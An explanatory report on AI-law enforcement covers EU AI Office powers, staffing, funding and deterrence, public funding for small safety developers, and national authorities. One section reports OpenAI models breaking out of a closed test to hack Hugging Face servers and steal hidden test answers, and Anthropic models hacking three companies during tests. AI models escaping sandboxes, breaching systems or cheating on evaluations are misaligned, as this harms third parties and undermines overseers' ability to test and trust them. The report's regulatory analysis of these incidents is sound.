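# Enforcing AI Rules and Funding Smaller Developers of AI Safety Research

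## What enforcement requires and how public funding reaches small developers

Artificial intelligence (AI) law sets rules for companies that build, sell or use AI systems. Some rules cover particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both, while California and New York have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Each law needs a public body to apply it. To detect and correct breaches, that body needs legal powers, a budget, skilled staff, technical access to the systems, and workable procedures, which together make up its enforcement capacity.

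Governments also pay for AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The largest companies do much of this work themselves, but public money can reach less-established developers: young firms, small non-profits and new research groups that lack large revenue, their own computing clusters or a record of public funding. Enforcement and funding overlap because agencies and research groups need the same scarce experts, and because a rule that costs a large company little may take a good part of a young firm's income.

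### Powers on paper

A legislature can create a power in one sentence, but using it takes people, money and access. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws and policies on online misinformation from around the world and built an index of how broad and severe their powers are. The index had almost no correlation with government effectiveness (r ≈ −0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The strength of a government's legal powers is therefore a poor guide to how well it can use them.

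That is indirect evidence, since the dataset has no figures for regulators' staff or budgets. The same study has more concrete figures from South Korean police, who made about 16 arrests from 793 reports of sexual deepfakes over three years. They set up a task force in 2024, and in the first nine months of that year they caught 387 suspects from 812 reports. Parliament widened the offence only that September, so new powers can explain little of the increase, though greater public attention may explain some of it.

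According to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, agencies need people who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it, as well as funding that continues after a strategy is announced. Such people are hard to hire because, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, governments often struggle to compete with private firms for AI talent.

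### From signal to appeal

The EU's procedure for general-purpose models is a useful template because the law spells out most of the steps. An action begins with a signal that something may be wrong, such as an incident report, a whistleblower's message or a complaint from a firm that has built its product on the model. A panel of independent scientists can also send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of these models. At this stage the agency needs a safe channel for reports and a few people who can identify the serious ones. Many signals will lead only to technical discussions with the provider, because the Commission tries these first and uses its formal powers only when discussions are not enough.

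The next step is to request information from the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Drafting it takes lawyers, and also engineers who know which records a developer is likely to keep. The agency also needs staff who can recognise a misleading answer, or the warning will have little force.

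The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if documents do not settle whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Someone who can only send questions to a model through an application programming interface (API), the ordinary connection for outside software, sees little beyond its answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore allows requests for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the machines that host it. The regulation allows at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. An agency needs secure facilities, engineers and often a large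 amount of computing time to use such access.

Testing requires the scarcest staff, people who can design experiments that bear on the legal question, run them and judge whether a failure is a fluke. For scale, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of METR, an evaluation organisation that employs 30 people and works almost exclusively on risks from frontier models acting as agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 full-time staff for the unit that enforces those rules. An agency can hire outsiders instead, but the implementing regulation requires the Commission to check their ownership, their security and their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In a field this small, that could rule out many of the best candidates. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI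 Act* (2025) points out that national authorities must also combine technical skill with knowledge of regulation and fundamental rights.

The Commission then has to turn a test result into a legal finding. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can inspect the file under confidentiality terms. Case handlers must separate business secrets from evidence document by document, which is slow work.

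If the finding stands, the agency chooses a remedy. *Article 93* lists the measures available to the European Commission, which range from bringing the provider into compliance, to reducing a systemic risk, to withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. Testers are still needed after the remedy is chosen, to check that the repaired model is safer.

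The provider can then go to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, so the agency needs money for litigation and evidence that it can still explain years later. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. A complex case can take up much of that time. Abbas and colleagues note that under a different law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years after opening proceedings against the social network X to reach a first decision, which X has challenged.

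### When a fine deters

A firm that only compares costs will obey a rule when

*p × F > S*

where *p* is the probability that the agency catches and punishes a breach, *F* is the penalty and *S* is what the firm saves by breaking the rule.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €50 million by skipping tests the law requires. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million, six times the saving. If the agency has a 20% chance of receiving a signal, a 50% chance of then proving the breach and a 50% chance of defending the full fine in court, *p* is 5%. The expected penalty is then €15 million, and the company gains €35 million on average by breaking the rule. Doubling the maximum fine would raise the expected penalty only to €30 million. At the same *p*, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion, a tenth of turnover, to make obeying cheaper. With the original fine, *p* would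 have to rise above one in six.

The Commission is also unlikely to impose the maximum fine routinely, because it must weigh the gravity and duration of each breach. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* describes how companies can treat penalties as a cost of doing business when they expect a breach to be profitable even after any fine. Managers whose pay depends on profits or share prices then have reason to go along unless they fear personal consequences. Good corporate governance may even make this worse where enforcement is weak, because controls that keep managers loyal to shareholders can push them towards profitable misconduct, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026).

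The probability *p* is partly in the company's own hands, because the company holds much of the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build a game-theoretic model around this. An AI vendor chooses how open to inspection its system will be and how much to do to reduce harm. A customer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. The vendor's expected penalty is

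*λF × q × (d + Δ)*

where *λF* is the scale of penalties, *q* the probability of harm, *d* the chance that the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and *Δ* the extra exposure from independent audits. Greater openness raises *d*, so the vendor offers exactly as much as procurement rules demand and stops there. The customer, for its part, monitors little if changing suppliers would be expensive, since evidence is of small use to a buyer who cannot leave.

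Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets every visible requirement but still does too little about harm. In their worked example, the best level of harm reduction for society is 0.60. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor chooses 0.23. Lowering switching costs alone raises this to 0.33, and adding strong independent audits raises it to 0.60. The parameters are invented for illustration, so the sizes of these effects mean little. Their direction is more informative, because it suggests that an audit right the vendor cannot obstruct works even where customers have no leverage.

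The simple condition omits several factors. A company can lose customers and staff after a public finding even when the fine is small, and *F* should include that loss. It should also include the cost of an order to withdraw a product. If withdrawal would cost the company in the example €1 billion in profit, a 5% chance of it adds €50 million to the expected penalty, which makes obeying the cheaper option. Such an order also ends the breach, regardless of the firm's calculations. However, an agency may hesitate to remove a model that thousands of businesses depend on, and a firm with few assets cannot pay a large fine. Fines are also a weak tool when the harm is too large for any later payment to compensate.

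### Where an agency's money comes from

Agencies get their money from the general budget, fees from the firms they regulate, fines, or a mix of these. In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed regulators of sectors such as energy, water and transport. OECD's *Financial resources* reports that of the 57 regulators that answered on this point, half relied only on fees, 28% only on the national budget and 22% on both.

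Funding from the government budget keeps an agency independent of the industry but exposes it to pressure from politicians. Nine in ten regulators in the survey had their budgets decided every year, and the OECD regards that decision as one of the points where undue influence is most likely. A minister who dislikes an investigation could block it by cutting its funding in the next budget, without having to forbid it. Annual funding also makes it harder to offer specialists a secure job.

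Fees make companies pay for the oversight their products require. US drug companies have paid them since 1992 to fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their trials. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends this model for checks on AI companies, provided that those who pay cannot choose their evaluator or influence the result. But fee income can fall when the industry has a bad year, and an agency that depends on a few large payers may become reluctant to upset them. Mixed funding does not clearly solve these problems. In the survey, 41% of regulators with both sources reported too little money over the previous five years, a higher share than in either of the other groups, though the survey cannot show why.

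Fines are the riskiest source. An agency that keeps them has a reason to pursue lucrative cases over important ones, and it loses that income if everyone obeys. It can also escape the legislature's control over its budget, a concern DeMuth and Greve (2016) raise about US agencies that finance themselves. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used to pass all its fines to the Treasury, but the ICO (2022) announced that it could keep some, up to a cap, to cover litigation costs that outside auditors check. Officials monitor the ICO's fine income for signs that it is enforcing rules to raise revenue. The retained fines are small compared with its total income of £111.9 million in 2025/26; the ICO's *March 2026 management accounts* (2026) show that they were £2.6 million more than it had budgeted.

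Faivre and Cen propose a tax on the AI sector as a steadier source of funding for oversight. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit taxes, which is an advantage over creating a new levy. But the money would still pass through the legislature unless the law reserved it for oversight, and companies could move the taxed activity abroad.

### Why governments pay for safety research, and how

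A method for finding hidden faults in AI models might cost €10 million to develop and be worth €2 million to each of 20 developers. The total benefit would be €40 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would recover only €2 million, so each does better by waiting for another to pay. Economists call such a method a public good because one firm's use leaves no less for the rest, and once the method is public, nobody can easily keep others from using it. The gap between the total benefit and the developer's own benefit widens when an accident would hurt people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

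Companies do pay for safety work that makes their products more reliable or protects their reputation. They can also keep some results secret, but then others lose much of the benefit. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for shared methods, independent testing and basic research. Organisations that assess AI companies now get most of their funding from philanthropy and from those companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Payments from the companies give assessors a motive to please the firms they examine.

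Governments can support less-established developers in several ways, which differ mainly in when the money arrives and who loses it if the work fails.

| Instrument | What the developer gets | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for agreed research, usually before or during the work | Mostly the government; the developer usually covers overruns |
| Prize | Money after reaching a published goal | The developer, which bears all its costs if it fails or a rival wins |
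| Procurement | A contract to supply research or a product | The developer under a fixed price; mostly the government if it reimburses costs |
| Computing time | Use of processors that the government owns or rents | The government for the machines, the developer for salaries |
| Equity investment | Money in exchange for part-ownership | The government and the other owners, who share losses and profits |

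For a group with no reserves, the timing of funding can matter more than the amount. A prize cannot pay this month's wages, and a purchasing office may ask for a record of past contracts that a new firm does not have. Grants suit such groups better, and Britain's AI Security Institute gives them to researchers who work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. A non-profit without shares cannot use equity funding. Computing time helps only if the machine suits the task and outsiders can use it, and Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's high place in published rankings does not show that it meets either condition.

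Whichever instrument a government picks, it has to consider additionality, which is how much of the work happens only because of public funding. If a firm would have spent €800,000 on a project anyway and spends €1 million after winning a €1 million grant, the grant has added €200,000 of research. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the grant, so evaluators compare winners with similar applicants who narrowly lost, or find some other stand-in. Additionality is plausibly higher for less-established developers, who have fewer other sources of money, but more of their projects may fail.

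### Fixed costs and capture

Rules also impose costs on these small firms. Some compliance costs, such as a legal opinion or a basic set of documents, are fixed, meaning they do not grow with the size of the firm. A fixed cost of €200,000 takes 20% of revenue from a firm that earns €1 million and 0.0002% from one that earns €100 billion. If the smaller firm has a profit margin of 10%, the cost is twice its profit. It might close or sell itself to a larger rival, and other small firms might never start. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting firms below a certain size or charging fees on a sliding scale, but an exemption is only safe if small firms cannot build dangerous systems.

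Large companies may therefore gain from a rule that costs them money, if it costs their rivals relatively more. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it should govern. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that officials who lack expertise turn to the leading companies for advice, and that those companies offer their own practices as the standard, which competitors with fewer resources or different designs then struggle to meet. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, injury and contract.

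That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Companies can capture an agency through expertise when it depends on them for knowledge, and an agency with its own engineers and its own access to models depends on them less. A rule that applies only to frontier developers also puts its fixed costs on the incumbents. The worry is better founded for rules that apply to every firm, and economists have looked for the effect in Europe's data protection law.

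## The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 within its department for digital policy. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). EU data protection law divides enforcement among 27 countries, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this division has slowed enforcement. Critics say that some national data protection authorities lack resources and apply the rules inconsistently. A single supervisor avoids the problems of divided enforcement, but no other authority can take over a case if the Office is short of staff.

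Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask for their cooperation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss the cyber risks of its model Claude Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described both responses and quoted a Commission spokesperson who promised to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the Office's powers began. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

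### Powers since August 2026

Cooperation became mandatory on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93) took effect. The Commission can demand information at the request of the panel of independent scientists if the panel justifies its request. The Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before it evaluates a model. It can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it uses any of the three powers.

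Such a dialogue can also end a case early. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. This suits a small office, because making a promise binding takes far less work than proving a breach. If the provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. If the evidence points to a breach and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also take interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market.

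Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to cooperate. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that withhold information or deny access to a model. But in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, Article 101 sets the same ceiling, 3% or €15 million, for a refusal as for a breach of the main duties. The lower figures probably come from a different article, which, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, applies to providers of AI systems that mislead a national authority. A lower ceiling for refusals would reward obstruction. A company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, faces a maximum fine of more than €9 billion. If refusing a test could cost it at most €3 billion, it might sensibly refuse any test it expected to fail.

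The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a firm with a turnover of €20 million, that is nine months' revenue. Article 101 sets no separate maximum for small firms, but the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the provider has made under the code of practice for general-purpose models.

Most small providers have lighter duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but only providers of models with systemic risk must test for and reduce large-scale dangers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. Small firms that build products on other companies' models also now have a dedicated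 channel for reporting a model provider that withholds information they need.

Amendments to the Act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect company premises and interview people there when supervising these systems, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such right for the models themselves. The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the August date for models in place.

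### How many people enforce the rules

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the fullest staff count, which came from a Commission official. In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. These two teams, with 72 people in total, do most of the enforcement work. They also write guidelines and advise national authorities, so probably fewer than 72 people work on cases at any one time.

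Other published counts differ from these. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Either team is close to that size, so she may have been counting one of them, or the people in both who handle cases. Earlier in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had "over 40" staff. A few departures before July, or a different way of counting temporary staff, would explain the gap between that figure and 38. Pisonero Hernández reports that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

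The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which happens to be the current size of the safety team. These are probably largely the same jobs advertised in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which seeks about 40 technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to join during 2027. An earlier plan, reported in MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had 53 posts, but some of those were for running a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under supervision.

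If the Commission fills all 38 posts and nobody leaves, the two teams will grow from 72 people to 110. That is more than the 100 that the lead drafters of the code of practice proposed for enforcing the model rules. But the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites the figure of 160 without the calculation behind it, so it is hard to know how many investigations or model tests it is based on. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

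The Office has also fallen short of its own hiring plans. In about September 2025, it had just over 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, bringing the whole Office to 160. By July 2026, it had 145.

### Why hiring is slow

AI Office jobs advertised in 2025 paid $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Transformer notes that this is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to improve an offer.

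Commission staff must also be citizens of an EU country, which narrows the field further, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays some staff more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities, has grown faster.

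A candidate for one of the 2027 jobs must register in the EU's recruitment database and separately declare an interest in working at the Office. When a post falls vacant, officials search the declarations for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. In earlier rounds the process took several months, and some candidates accepted other offers while they waited.

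Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Cases can run for ten years before any appeal, so the engineer who runs a decisive test may have left by the time a judge asks about it.

The Office has still attracted some well-regarded specialists, including Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller, who came from Google. Senior posts have been harder to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant in September 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, now holds it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

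### Paying for supervision

All of this hiring depends on the EU's general budget. According to the recruitment notice, the Commission may postpone or stop it, depending on the outcome of talks on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. A technologist with another offer has to weigh that risk as well as the salary.

The Commission has a steadier source of money for enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Under Article 43, the largest platforms and search engines pay an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income in the previous year. The AI Act puts no such fee on model providers, so the Commission's work on AI models has to compete for money with everything else the EU pays for.

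A fee for model providers would not have to be large. Assuming each employee costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, the 160 staff Pour Demain recommended would cost €24 million a year. That is about 0.008% of the yearly turnover of a company the size of Alphabet. Computing time for tests would add to the cost, perhaps substantially.

The platform fee is capped at a share of profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An exact copy would therefore raise nothing from AI developers while they make losses, which can last for years as they spend heavily. A fee based on turnover would avoid this. If it applied only to models with systemic risk, most small developers would pay nothing, but the Office would depend on a handful of companies for its income. The Commission would need to set the fee by formula, so that no payer could bargain over it during an investigation.

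### Borrowed expertise

The Office makes up for some of its staff shortage with outside experts. Its main source of advice is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before the enforcement powers began. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, which saves time because other evaluators have to go through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure. However, the panel is an advisory body and provides less capacity than 60 full-time investigators would.

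The European Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. ENISA contributes cybersecurity expertise. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models without relying on providers' claims. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, adds that the Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

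Outside evaluators are useful for carrying out tests, but officials still have to decide which legal duty a test bears on, check the result and defend it against the provider's lawyers. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. A provider can object that an appointed expert lacks independence or competence, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider proves the objection.

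### The Hugging Face breach

Days before the Office's powers took effect, a case arose that seemed well suited to them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models in a closed environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, they did this to cheat on the test by stealing its hidden answers. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Financial Express reported that both developers briefed the Commission.

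Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act covers these incidents, partly because of their timing. In July, providers already had to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not yet compel answers or impose fines. A provider could therefore argue that a fine for conduct before 2 August would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that weak security had continued after that date.

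Another obstacle is that these models acted during a test inside the company. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, so if one of the models was not yet on sale, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. The underlying weakness, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, is that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. An agent that breaks out of a test before release does not fit those assumptions.

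The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act applies to models before release. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power to evaluate as extending to unreleased models. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its launch.

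Even if the Act applies, a break-in alone does not breach it. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI intentionally or negligently failed in a duty, for example by assessing the risk poorly, protecting the model badly or not reporting a serious incident. OpenAI could answer that it had taken reasonable precautions against a flaw nobody knew about. Before ordering OpenAI to reduce the risk, the Commission would need an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU. An attack by an American company's models on an American platform is only indirect evidence of such a risk, though the case is stronger if European customers can use the same models.

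### The first information requests

The Office first used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

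According to Mondaq, the Office sent two sets of questions. The first asked how providers guard against theft and misuse of their models and against the models' own behaviour, whether outside evaluators test the models, and how providers monitor their use after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. It required them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law. Borak and Arab 48 also link the figure of 30 to safety questions, so it is unclear how many companies received those. Mätzler describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, which may explain the overlap.

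The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, which the Office had found insufficient. The subjects match the August questions on safety, so these were probably the same requests. The Office has therefore approached the Hugging Face breach through an information request so far. This allows it to ask whether OpenAI met its duties without first deciding whether the breach itself falls under the Act.

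Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could have misled some recipients. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about the AI systems that the Office supervises, although they can be liable for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. A provider must supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not.

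Many smaller developers probably received the copyright questions, because the largest ones were already in talks with the Office. Writing a summary of training data adds to a young firm's fixed costs, but the duty to publish one was a year old by then, except for older models with a transitional period, and firms that had complied had already paid for it.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Its two enforcement teams had 72 people, little more than two for each company even if they did nothing else. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings, ordered an evaluation or fined a model provider by early December.

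### Early force or patient dialogue

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission in an open letter to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, the signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Because the Office has a small staff, Touzet wants it to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and to act before a major accident forces it to.

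Some smaller firms also wanted more action. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with "silence". Such firms build on large developers' models and can suffer when those models misbehave, which gives some of them reason to want an active regulator.

The Commission says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and the Office intends to continue and intensify the technical talks it began in 2025. Talks are practical because providers know far more about their models than the Office does, and may share more in a technical discussion than in a letter edited by their lawyers. Talks also take less staff time than proceedings. But a provider can talk for months and change little, and this risk is greater when it doubts that the Office could prove a case against it.

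Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Within months of that law's main duties taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these led to a fine in the first year, yet Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings. The AI Office is somewhat less well placed, since the platform team was larger and had experience from competition cases. Still, the precedent suggests that early requests and proceedings can influence companies well before any fine. A rushed fine would be riskier, particularly over the Hugging Face breach, where the law is unclear and a defeat in court could narrow the AI Act for every later case.

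The Commission has also promised more trust to companies that sign the code of practice and closer scrutiny to those that do not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. The August questions on copyright likewise went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks. If the Office continues this approach, companies that cooperate will save time and legal fees, and its staff can spend more time on the others.

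Pressure from Washington makes forceful action politically riskier. In July 2026, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading model developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response. The fine against Google shows that the Commission will sometimes act anyway, but a team with long experience of competition law handled that case. An AI case would depend on a much newer team, which is still waiting for the 2027 budget to add 38 staff.

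## National authorities and regulatory sandboxes in the EU

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many of the products that their developers build on them. The 27 member states supervise most other AI systems. If a small company in Lyon builds recruitment software on one of OpenAI's models, the Office supervises the model and French authorities supervise the software. National authorities also supervise some systems built by the underlying model's developer, such as those that help judges or run critical infrastructure, and most organisations that use AI rather than make it.

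Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test and certify products. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and training data, inspect premises without notice, order a system off the market and impose fines. Under certain conditions they can also obtain source code. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

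The Act's most demanding rules apply to AI systems it calls high-risk, such as software that filters job applicants. Most providers of these systems assess their own compliance, and no regulator approves the product before sale. An authority therefore has to find breaches among products already in use, and it can be hard to tell which products the rules cover. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. It used a draft of the Act, so the share may be lower under the final text.

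### Which states have named their authorities

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By 17 June 2026, only nine had designated both kinds of authority, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Twelve more had drafted a law, made an announcement or designated one authority, and six had appointed none. Germany's law took effect in July, which brought the number with both to at least ten.

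Other counts measure slightly different things. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed contact points for eight states, three of them provisional. It omitted Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force, so it understates progress. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in 30 European countries and finds that two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. But it includes some plans as well as working authorities. For example, it classes Austria and Belgium as centralised, although neither had appointed a market surveillance authority by the June count.

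Germany chose a large existing regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which oversees telecoms, energy, post and railways. It became the country's market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the digital ministry's September 2025 draft law planned 100 full-time posts, more than the 72 people in the AI Office's two enforcement teams. At €150,000 per post, including overheads, the posts would cost about €15 million a year. The Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, added a clause that requires the government to review the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then, the authority will have enforced high-risk rules for less than two months.

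Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. This gave the agency time to recruit and learn, but the national law needed to complete the system was still a draft in June 2026. Ireland also moved quickly, but it assigned enforcement to 15 existing bodies and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them, with a target date of 2 August 2026. The Irish government said the country was among the few states fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). Yet Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) still listed Ireland and Spain among the countries with only proposed laws on authorities' powers and penalties.

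A distributed model draws on existing sector knowledge. A medicines regulator understands clinical evidence, and a financial supervisor knows how banks lend. But each body also needs someone who understands AI. If Ireland had as many posts per inhabitant as the German draft provides, it would have six or seven, fewer than one for every two authorities. Ireland probably needs more, since many technology companies have their European headquarters there.

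Article 70 requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and equipment, but sets no minimum. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that in 2026, states were still deciding how large their authorities should be. The number of states with a named authority is therefore an upper limit on the number ready to enforce the Act.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus amendments took effect and postponed them. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

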